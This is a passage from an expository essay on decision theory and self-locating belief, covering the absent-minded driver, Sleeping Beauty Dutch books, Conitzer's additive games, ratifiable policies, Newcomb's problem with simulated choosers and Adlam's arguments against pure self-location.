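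Suppose a UDT agent gives each copy's welfare a weight halfway between its probabilities under SSA and SIA. Instances that remember mostly being copied will bet on copying in the next round, and those that remember mostly not being copied will bet against it. After five rounds with copying and three without, the evidence favours SIA by 10² to 1. An instance with this history has the same values as before, but it knows that its choice mainly affects people who have a large weight under SIA and a small one under SSA, so it chooses what is best for them.

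This answers the objection that UDT must ignore what a repeatedly copied person sees. The post then suggests building a robustly selfish agent the same way, by giving it a prior over different kinds of selfishness and letting it learn. But what it learns depends on the prior its designers chose. If they had used only the weights from SSA, it would keep betting against copying no matter how many times it remembered being copied. The post concedes that we can't say, from a neutral point of view, what the agent is learning.

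## Which self-locating beliefs suit which decision theory

A UDT agent compares whole policies, so it never has to work out where it is. Most people decide when the moment comes, based on what they then believe about their situation. If some of those beliefs are self-locating, whether people follow the ex ante optimal policy depends on how they divide their credence among the places they might be and on what they infer from their present act about their other acts.

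### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a problem in which a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

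His plan has to give the same instruction for both intersections. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p):

V(p) = p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

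Suppose he sets off with this plan, reaches an intersection and thinks again. Over many trips, he would reach the first intersection every time and the second two thirds of the time. A thirder gives each position credence in proportion to how often he would be there, so his credence is 3/5 for the first intersection and 2/5 for the second. If he uses CDT, he assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection whatever he does at this one:

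- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Since both acts are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

A halfer instead gives each complete trip the probability it had in the bar, and divides that probability equally among its intersections. A third of trips end at the first exit and the rest include both intersections, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If he uses CDT, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he abandons the plan and continues. If he uses EDT, he expects to use the same probability at both intersections, whatever he chooses. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so reaching one doesn't rule out any trip. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and keeps to the plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

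A thirder can also go wrong by assuming too much about his other acts. If he thinks a new probability would apply both here and at any later intersection, he will want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein called the problem a paradox because the driver wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that this doesn't make him inconsistent. On their view, a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) asked why he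 should treat a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is much the same disagreement as the one between CDT and EDT.

Their reply also describes a puzzle due to Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. In the bar, the driver values the trip at 4/3, but at an intersection the thirder values it at 8/5. If somebody offered him 1.5 to give up the trip, he would accept in the bar and refuse at an intersection, although he was always going to reach one. The thirder's value is higher because he gives extra weight to trips with two intersections, which end better. If the offer stands at every intersection, accepting it is the best policy, but a thirder who uses CDT and expects to refuse it will refuse.

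In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's variants, a program chooses for the driver, and at each intersection he can replace it for the rest of the trip. Suppose his program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he kept the program at any earlier intersection, replacing it seems to be worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 9/5, while keeping it is worth 8/5. Piccione and Rubinstein take such cases as further evidence that the problem is ambiguous, since intuitively a rational driver would keep his program. But the option to replace the program creates a new problem, in which the best plan is to replace it with probability 1/4 at each intersection. This plan is worth 1.375. A thirder who uses CDT and expects to follow it at the other intersection finds keeping and replacing equally good.

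### Two sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used one to argue that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. The philosopher R. A. Briggs later devised one against thirders who use EDT, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes. In whole dollars, the bets are:

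| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock, on Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Hitchcock, at each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | $16 − 2 × $9 = −$2 |
| Briggs, on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Briggs, at each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$14 + 2 × $6 = −$2 |

Beauty knows all the terms in advance. The bookmaker has to offer the second bet at every waking, since an offer made only on Monday would tell her what day it was. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, so each Sunday bet has an expected gain of $1.50 and she accepts it. Whether she loses for certain then depends on what she does when she wakes:

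| Expected gain from the waking bet | Hitchcock | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder using CDT | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| Halfer using EDT | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| Halfer using CDT | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| Thirder using EDT | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

The halfer who uses CDT considers one bet at a time, so she values Hitchcock's bet at 1/2 × $11 − 1/2 × $9 = $1. She accepts it and loses $2 however the coin lands. The thirder who uses EDT expects to bet the same way at both wakings if the coin lands tails, so she values Briggs's bet at 1/3 × −$19 + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67. She accepts it and also loses $2 however the coin lands. The halfer who uses EDT and the thirder who uses CDT refuse both bets.

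The pattern comes from how much weight each agent gives tails relative to heads when she bets a dollar at every waking. She makes the bet twice after tails and once after heads, so she should give tails twice the weight. A thirder who uses CDT gets this ratio from her credences of 2/3 and 1/3. A halfer who uses EDT has equal credences, but counts two bets after tails because her choice is evidence that she makes the same choice at both wakings. A halfer who uses CDT leaves out the second waking, so her ratio is 1 to 1. A thirder who uses EDT counts it twice, once in her credences and once in her bets, so her ratio is 4 to 1. If tails led to ten wakings, the correct ratio would be 10 to 1, but the halfer who uses CDT would still use 1 to 1 and the thirder who uses EDT would use 100 to 1.

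EDT suits halfers because it already accounts for the number of linked choices. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* explains the causal halfer's trouble by comparing such bets to a prisoner's dilemma between clones. In that dilemma, EDT advises against the choice that costs each clone $10 on average.

The double counting doesn't require memory loss. In a case from Paul Christiano, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes, you think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and a 99% reliable calculator reports that it is true. Your odds should now be 99 to 1. But suppose many copies of you have such calculators, and you care equally about all their winnings. About 99 times as many copies see this report if the statement is true. If you update to 99 to 1 and then use EDT to count those copies' bets as well, you will bet at odds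 of about 9,800 to 1, although the best policy is to bet at 99 to 1. The deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem made a similar mistake when they updated to 90% and then assumed that the other deciders would follow their reasoning.

A thirder who uses EDT could avoid Briggs's bets by committing on Sunday to refuse the second one. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that it is a mistake to accept that bet without such a commitment.

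### Games in which payouts add up

Conitzer proved that a thirder who uses CDT maximises her ex ante expected payout in every additive game. Conitzer calls a game additive if Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she wakes, and the amount each act adds to her total doesn't depend on her other acts.

Suppose a coin result has probability P and leads to a certain waking. A policy's value weights the payout at that waking by P. The thirder's credence that she is at that waking is P/N, where N is the average number of wakings that she can't tell apart from this one. Her act doesn't change N, so dividing the weights by N doesn't change which act is best.

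A halfer who uses CDT has no such guarantee. In Conitzer's example, pressing Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and pressing Right pays $2 at each waking if it landed tails. She values Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right at 1/2 × $2 = $1, so she presses Left. This earns $1.50 on average, but always pressing Right would earn 1/2 × $4 = $2. If Left pays $5 instead, a thirder who uses EDT wrongly presses Right, because she values Left at 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 and Right at 2/3 × $4 = $2.67. Always pressing Left would earn more, at $2.50 on average.

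The halfer who uses EDT does well in both versions, but Conitzer found an additive game in which she doesn't. A three-sided coin is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. We can picture the wakings as taking place in rooms of two colours:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Beauty wakes | Red room | Green room | Once in each |
| Each press of Left pays | $3 | $3 | $0 |
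| Each press of Right pays | $0 | $0 | $2 |

Always pressing Left earns 2/3 × $3 = $2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 1/3 × $4 = $1.33. When Beauty wakes in a red room, she rules out tails and gives heads and edge credence 1/2 each. Waking in a green room is the mirror image, so what she presses now is strong evidence of what she would press there. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × $4 = $2 and Left at $1.50, and presses Right. Pairing EDT with halfing works only if she treats her choice as evidence about wakings she can't tell apart from this one, and not about others that merely resemble it.

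Earnings are an unreliable test of credences in games that aren't additive. James Shaw designed such a game, in which a thirder earns $200 when she could have averaged $250, and argued that this counts against thirders. Conitzer responded with Three Awakenings, the game in which a causal decision theorist presses Right three times and gets $100 instead of $200, although nobody disputes her credences.

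Conitzer then added a biased coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, Beauty plays the original game. If it lands tails, she still wakes three times, but she gets $100 for each press of Left and nothing for Right. Since she wakes three times either way, halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 99%. With that credence she presses Right, as before, and averages $99. If she wrongly thought tails was 99% likely, she would press Left and average 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201, about twice as much.

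### Best policies and stable ones

The driver could keep to the best plan because it allowed him to leave his choice to chance. Beauty can do the same in the original Three Awakenings game. If she presses Right with probability r at each waking, her expected payout is:

V(r) = 200(1 − r)³ + 900r(1 − r)² + 100r³

If she uses CDT and expects to follow this policy at the other two wakings, pressing Right now is worth 100 × (1 − 8r(1 − r)) dollars more than pressing Left. She has no reason to depart from her policy if this difference is zero, or if it is positive and she always presses Right. That leaves three policies:

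| Probability of pressing Right | Expected payout |
|---|---|
| 0.146 | $220.71 |
| 0.854 | $79.29 |
| 1 | $100 |

The first is the best of all policies and the second is the worst. A causal decision theorist can therefore follow the best policy if she already expects to, but if she expects to follow either of the other two, her reasoning won't lead her to switch. An evidential decision theorist sets all three probabilities at once and chooses the first policy.

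*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls a policy ratifiable if someone who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best policy is ratifiable for a thirder who uses CDT, if she can randomise and the instances linked to her are exact copies. Cooper and colleagues look for a similar result for cases where the agent faces a predictor.

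Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the policies ratifiable in this sense are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the problem of maximising the policy's value. These points satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, which means roughly that no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the value in proportion to the size of the change. Every optimum is such a point, but so are some policies that are only locally best, and even some minimums.

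To see why thirder credences lead to these points, suppose the driver makes exiting slightly more likely. The change applies at both intersections, but if it is small enough, its effect is almost exactly the sum of its effects at each intersection alone. Each effect counts in proportion to how often he reaches that intersection, and a thirder's credences have the same proportions, so when he compares exiting with continuing, he is measuring the slope of V at his present policy. At the best plan he makes 5/3 choices per trip on average, and V rises with the probability of either act at a rate of 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3. Because the rates are equal, shifting probability from one act to the other gains nothing.

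Tewolde and colleagues also show that every best policy is stable for a halfer who uses EDT, and that every policy stable for her is stable for a thirder who uses CDT. They assume that her choice is evidence only about what she does in situations she can't tell apart from her current one. If the game has only one kind of situation, as in Three Awakenings, the halfer who uses EDT always picks a best policy. With more than one kind, she can also settle on a policy that isn't best. Suppose she wakes first in a red room and then in a green one, remembering nothing, and gets $200 if she presses Right both times, $100 if she presses Left both times and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press Left in the other room, she does best to press Left in this one.

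Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* found that the result for CDT depends on how the agent's ignorance is structured. A driver might recognise the first intersection but, at the second, be unable to tell which one he is at. The sets of positions he can't rule out at the two intersections then differ but overlap, so they don't divide his possible positions into separate groups. Board gives an example of this general kind in which the best plan isn't ratifiable, and shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

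Comparing whole policies avoids these traps, but it can take a great deal of computation. Efficient methods can find the best policy for an agent with a perfect memory. For an agent that forgets, Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected payout is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. This holds even if all the agent's choices feel the same to it. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any stable policy reaches a given payout, both for a thirder who uses CDT and for a halfer who uses EDT.

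Finding some stable policy, good or bad, appears easier. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), efficient methods can find one to moderate precision for either pairing, although for EDT this requires a limit on the number of acts available in each situation. Very high precision is harder. The problem is then among the hardest in a class called CLS for CDT with thirding, and among the hardest in a larger class called PLS for EDT with halfing. Repeated small improvements can solve the problems in both classes, but the number of steps may be huge.

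This gives self-locating beliefs a practical use that doesn't depend on whether they are true. An agent that can't search all policies can start with one, compare the available acts using thirder credences, shift probability towards the better act and repeat. This is hill climbing on V, and it may stop at a policy far from the best. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT with thirding is preferable for some purposes because it is easier to compute.

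They are interested in these games partly because some artificial agents forget in predictable ways. An AI driving assistant that takes over after serious mistakes might have to judge the driver's skill without being allowed to store information about past mistakes. Copies of a program that recommends content may run on thousands of phones without contact with each other. Its designers would learn little if every copy recommended the same thing, so the best policy is partly random. Developers may also test a program in simulations that it won't remember when they deploy it.

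In such cases, the designers choose one program for every run before any run begins, and they get the average result of its policy. They therefore have good reason to judge the program from their standpoint before the runs. They may still use thirder credences to improve it, but they don't have to suppose that any of its copies is uncertain about which copy it is.

### Reading beliefs off choices

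If Beauty will pay up to £2/3 for Armstrong's tails coupon, she might be a thirder who uses CDT, a halfer who uses EDT or someone who follows Armstrong's theory. Offering her more bets of the same kind won't help us find out which. As long as the payouts are additive and her choice is evidence only about wakings that feel the same, the thirder and the halfer will make the same choices, except when options tie.

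Causal and evidential decision theorists choose differently in some games. In Three Awakenings, a causal decision theorist may be stuck pressing Right, while an evidential one mostly presses Left. In the game with the three-sided coin, the thirder who uses CDT presses Left and the halfer who uses EDT presses Right. But each agent's credences about where they are and how the coin landed are the same in both games, so the different choices reflect their decision rules and aren't evidence about whose self-locating beliefs are better.

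If we already know that Beauty uses CDT and wants the largest total payout, her bets reveal her credences, and Conitzer's theorem gives her a reason to be a thirder. If she uses EDT, the same goal gives her a reason to be a halfer in the cases where halfing works with EDT. One could take this as a reason to settle the dispute about decision theory first and then adopt the matching credences. But it would be odd if learning that one's choices are evidence about other choices changed how likely it was that a coin had landed heads. Conitzer also points out that a committed halfer may deny that credences have to maximise ex ante payouts.

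To remove the influence of the decision rule, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments and gets an immediate reward, such as chocolate. Suppose she can choose between getting a piece if the coin landed tails and taking an independent 60% chance of a piece. She doesn't care what happens at her other waking, so it makes no difference whether she uses CDT or EDT. A thirder bets on tails, and a halfer takes the 60% chance.

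Her choice now reveals her credence, but it is hard to say whether she chose well. If she always bets on tails, she gets chocolate at two thirds of all wakings, but in only half of all experiments. She wants chocolate at this waking, so she cares about neither average. To say how likely she is to get it, we would have to know how likely it is that this waking follows tails, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

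## Treating a prediction of oneself as a place one might be

A thirder who uses CDT can follow the best policy when exact copies of her make all the choices that matter. Newcomb's problem seems to have only one chooser, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. But if the predictor simulates the agent to make its prediction, the agent and the simulation are both choosers.

Neal discussed this possibility in 2006, some twenty years after writing a paper on it that the journal *Mind* rejected. He argued that because people can base a choice on any memory or passing thought, a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating their thinking in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would also be conscious and would feel as if it were standing in front of two boxes. Someone facing the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant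 or the simulation.

Suppose she gives a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation and 1/2 to being the real participant, and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000.

gain from taking one box = 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

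CDT therefore recommends taking one box. If she is the simulation, her choice affects what goes in the box without changing the past, because she chooses before the predictor fills it. If both the simulation and the real chooser take one box, the payout is $999,000 higher than if both take two. Taking one box is better whenever her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1,001, not only when it is 1/2.

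Nozick supported taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into them and would always advise taking both. Neal replied that the friend may not be there if the predictor has simulated the participant but not the friend.

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same conclusion by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines a participant who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in a few words connected with it, and takes one box because the total is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to reproduce the memory. Commenters objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes someone takes. One added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether the participant knew and accepted it. This is a good objection,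 because people convinced by the argument may be easy to predict without a simulation.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts that a less accurate predictor need not simulate anybody. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, he suggests, a predictor might be right 80% of the time by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. EDT still favours one box, but Neal would take both, since nobody in the town could be a simulation. He thinks CDT is right both for predictors that simulate people and for those that don't, but that one has to know how the predictor works before applying CDT.

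Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. A participant now has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and her choice as a simulation matters only if the other two disagree. If everyone takes one box with probability p, then:

gain from taking one box = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

The best policy is p ≈ 0.99983, where the gain is zero and she has no reason to change. It earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal concludes that the real and simulated participants can't be a single person who necessarily makes one choice. But the formula also gives −$250 when p is 0. If she expects everyone to take both boxes, her vote as a simulation can't change the majority, so she takes both and leaves with $1,000. A causal decision theorist who thinks she might be a simulation can therefore stick to the best policy, but she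 won't necessarily arrive at it.

### A predictor that sometimes guesses

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with a probability of 1/2. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent can't tell which of three positions it is in, much like Sleeping Beauty:

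| Position | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box if they use CDT. Now put $400,000 in it. Taking one box is still the better policy, since it earns 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 on average, while taking both earns 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. At the moment of choice, the gain from taking one box is:

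- Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667
- Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

The thirder takes one box and the halfer takes both. The thirder expects to gain $66,667 by taking one box instead of two, and multiplying that gain by the average of 1.5 choosers gives the $100,000 difference between the policies. The thirder switches to two boxes when the transparent box holds more than $500,000, which is also when taking both becomes the better policy. The halfer switches too early, at about $333,333.

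The halfer's choice also depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. Suppose it always runs one simulation, but an assistant mistakenly reverses the result a quarter of the time. Each policy earns what it did before, but halfers and thirders now both have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. If the simulation takes one box, the chance that the opaque box is full rises from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $500,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $400,000 = $50,000, so the halfer takes one box too.

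### When simulations can stand in for a dependence

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a dependant, and describe the dependence by a function F. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

Simulations can model a dependence if the dependant could produce its behaviour by sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results. This is provably possible exactly when the probability of each of the dependant's acts can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. For example, suppose the agent has two possible acts, with probabilities p and 1 − p. One sample is enough to produce an act with probability 1/4 + p/2, because this equals 3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 −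 p). But no fixed number of samples can produce an act with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1/2. When p is 1/2, the samples might by chance all come out as they would if p were 0. The rule could not then produce the act, so the act's probability would be less than 1.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses at two wakings, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 2 if both twins defect. Cooperating costs her 2, and Theodora's cooperation brings her 3. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability:

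F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority did, and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. A thirder would therefore assign credence 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being a simulation.

If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, it matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that waking by 2/3, and this brings Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking:

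gain from cooperating = 6/7 × 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.88, the best policy, which earns 2.19 on average. It is also zero when p is about 0.36, the worst policy, which earns 1.68. Always defecting is stable too, and earns 2.08.

In another version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This square root isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce the probability exactly. With enough simulations, we can approximate it as closely as we like, as we can any continuous function of p.

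To avoid relying on simulations, Cooper and colleagues propose "generalised generalised thirding". They take the thirder's usual measure, the average number of visits to a position, and multiply it by a weight:

credence in a position ∝ weight of the dependant there × average number of visits

The weights must be large enough to account for how the dependant's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Since a dependant may follow the agent only loosely, the method also converts each of the agent's acts into probabilities for the dependant's acts. The method works for any differentiable F, and every best policy is then ratifiable for an agent that uses CDT.

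For the drugged twin, they give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 at each waking. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. If she cooperates, she loses 2 if she is herself and gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average if she is at one of Theodora's wakings. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates, which is the best policy.

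The method fails when the predictor's behavior jumps in response to a small change in the agent's policy. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But if the agent expects to follow that policy, it knows the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So any nonzero credence in being real makes drinking look better. Ordinary simulations would almost always miss a one-in-a-million chance of drinking, but this predictor would poison the wine just as if drinking were certain.

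The agent and its simulation must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor puts $3 in the box that its simulation doesn't take. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, picking a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they are bound to make the same choice, any box the agent buys will be empty, so it should buy neither. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation's choice, it will give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of holding the $3, so CDT always recommends buying one.

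### Whether a prediction can be "me"

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. They reason that identifying with something might depend only on its behaviour or function, and that a perfect prediction always matches what the agent does.

However, a process can match an agent's behaviour without functioning as she does. Suppose a predictor could read people's choices from a gene. The test result would match the agent's choice, but nothing in the laboratory would think about which boxes to take. "I might be the test result" is hard to understand as a belief about where one is, because a test result can't be someone wondering which boxes to take. Aaronson's definition avoids this problem only if predicting a person well enough requires reproducing her thinking.

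A simulation could also reproduce every step of a person's reasoning without having any experiences. Neal thinks a person knows she isn't such a simulation, so she should treat its prediction like one based on library records and take both boxes. But the simulation would reason the same way, conclude that it had experiences and must be real, and take both boxes too. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty, and the person would get only $1,000, even though she was right that she wasn't the simulation.

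Dai's oracle can't use its experiences to rule out being a simulation, because it has none whether it is the original or a copy. A predictor could run the oracle's program with the same input on a faster computer, and the program would have no information showing which run it was. If a conscious simulation of a person is a candidate for what that person might be, a non-sentient simulation of the oracle seems an equally good candidate for what the oracle might be. Neal wonders whether two runs of an artificial intelligence would be two conscious beings or one, and whether the answer matters. The oracle's decision doesn't depend on this. It only has to find that the predictor's calculation depends on its answer and compare $1,000,000 with $1,000.

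### Beliefs or bookkeeping

If a predictor runs a simulation that has the same evidence as the agent, a credence in being that simulation is an ordinary self-locating belief. It is less clear what the credence means when there is no simulation. Here are three ways to model the 75% predictor, with $400,000 in the transparent box:

| Model of the predictor | Thirder's credence in being simulated | Gain from taking one box |
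|---|---|---|
| It runs a simulation only after tails | 1/3 | $66,667 |
| It always runs one, and an assistant reverses a quarter of the results | 1/2 | $50,000 |
| It also runs a second simulation and ignores it | 2/3 | $33,333 |

All three models lead to the same choice. If an agent knows which one is true, the credences are beliefs about three different situations. But if the predictor relies on bowling scores, all three models fit the predictor's success rate equally well, and no fact about the agent's location makes one of the credences correct.

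Cooper and colleagues point out that their credences are not unique. For the drugged twin, they also work out a set that gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself instead of 1/6, and she still cooperates. They also allow an agent some credence in being somewhere it would see something different. Twins with differently coloured shoes may still choose alike, so a causal decision theorist can benefit from having some credence in being the other twin. But a twin who can see that her shoes are blue has excellent evidence that she isn't the twin in red shoes, and her belief about who she is should respond to that evidence.

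These credences seem only to record how other things change with the agent's policy, in a form that CDT can use. Calculating them requires knowing F, and anyone who knows F can compare the policies directly. The credences may still help an agent that improves its policy in small steps. However, Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, and it is hard to see how credences chosen to fit a policy could justify it.

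A causal decision theorist may also object that defenders of this approach judge policies by an evidential standard, namely what one would expect on learning that the agent follows the policy. If the prediction depends on the agent's DNA at birth, a later commitment can't affect it. The defenders acknowledge that CDT would still recommend taking both boxes in that case, even to someone planning in advance.

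### Agents that don't care about their copies

Even when an agent really is unsure whether it is a simulation, CDT may still recommend taking both boxes, depending on what the agent wants. Suppose each instance cares only about what happens to itself, and the predictor switches off the simulation as soon as it has chosen. The simulation gets nothing either way, so taking one box instead of both has an expected gain of −1/2 × $1,000 = −$500, and CDT recommends taking both.

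Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about her future self. But a physically selfish person can care about her own body tomorrow without caring about a duplicate. And even if her values are strange, a decision theory is supposed to help her act on them.

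Twins are a harder case for CDT. Suppose two exact copies of a program each want money only for themselves, and each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000. They are certain to choose alike, yet CDT recommends taking the $1,000, as it does in any dilemma between twins. Neither copy knows which one it is, but this doesn't change the recommendation, because either copy gets $1,000 more by taking the money. Even if the copies wore different coloured hats and knew which one they were, their choices might still be almost certain to match.

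The method of Cooper and colleagues leads the copies to cooperate. If the first copy treats the second as a simulation of itself and gives each position a credence of 1/2, sending the money has an expected gain of $499,500, as in Newcomb's problem. But this assumes that the first copy, if it were in the second copy's position, would still want the first copy to have the money. The second copy actually wants the money for itself, so the calculation reaches the right answer from a false description of one position.

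The appeal of taking one box may not come from thoughts about simulation. If you practised with play money before the real choice, you might find that the opaque box was always full when you took it alone and empty when you took both, even if you chose on impulse, changed your mind at the last moment or followed an elaborate rule. You would probably then expect taking one box to make you rich, before you had any theory of how the predictor worked. A causal decision theorist could reply that only a detailed simulation could anticipate such arbitrary choices, so the practice rounds are evidence that you might be a simulation. This reply doesn't work for the two copies, who can be certain to match without either simulating the other.

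## Whether self-locating beliefs are justified apart from decisions

Choosing self-locating credences based on the policies they support makes sense only if nothing else determines what they should be. In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam argues that nothing else does, at least for credences that are purely about location. Other philosophers think some of these credences are right and others wrong, even when nobody has a decision to make.

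### Waking late and waking as a copy

Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know what time it is. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. In each possible world the sleeper wakes at only one time that morning, so her uncertainty about the time is uncertainty about which world is actual. The time she woke depends on how long she slept, and a stranger with the same information could have the same credences about it.

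Self-locating uncertainty is pure when all the places one might be are in the same world. Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, imagines that scientists put you to sleep, create seven duplicates of you, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow, and destroy your original body. When you wake, you don't know what colour your hair is, but an outsider who knows where each duplicate is has nothing left to find out. No physical process put you in one duplicate rather than another, so we can't study such a process to see whether it favours red hair over green.

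A small change to a case can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Suppose exactly one of the dyes stings, you don't know which, and you wake with sore eyes. You are now wondering which dye stings, which is a question about what the world is like. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty mixes the two kinds. Adlam thinks the double halfers are right about the coin, but on this view Beauty can divide her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday however she likes.

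### Whose winnings count

Adlam's first argument is about betting. Scientists make five copies of you, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and keep them in comas for a year. Each copy gets food in proportion to her number, so the copies end up with very different masses. When they wake, and before they can tell how heavy they are, each bets on her own number. They are in identical states, so they all make the same bet. If a correct bet wins £1 and each copy's mass is proportional to her number, the results are:

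| All five bet on | Total winnings | Winnings weighted by share of total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | 2/18 |
| 2 | £1 | 2/18 |
| 4 | £1 | 4/18 |
| 10 | £1 | 10/18 |

If the copies want the largest total, they should bet on 1, as if each had given equal credence to being any of the five. If they care more about heavier copies, they should bet on 10, as if they were probably heavy. In general, they should bet as if:

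credence in being a copy = weight given to her winnings / sum of all the weights

Adlam borrows the term "caring measure" for such weights. Once the copies have decided whose winnings count, they have nothing left to find out, whereas someone who bets on a die still has to find out whether it is loaded after deciding what she wants. Practical rationality can't require us to care about particular people, so Adlam concludes that it can't require particular pure credences either. Armstrong's coupon prices similarly depended on Beauty's values.

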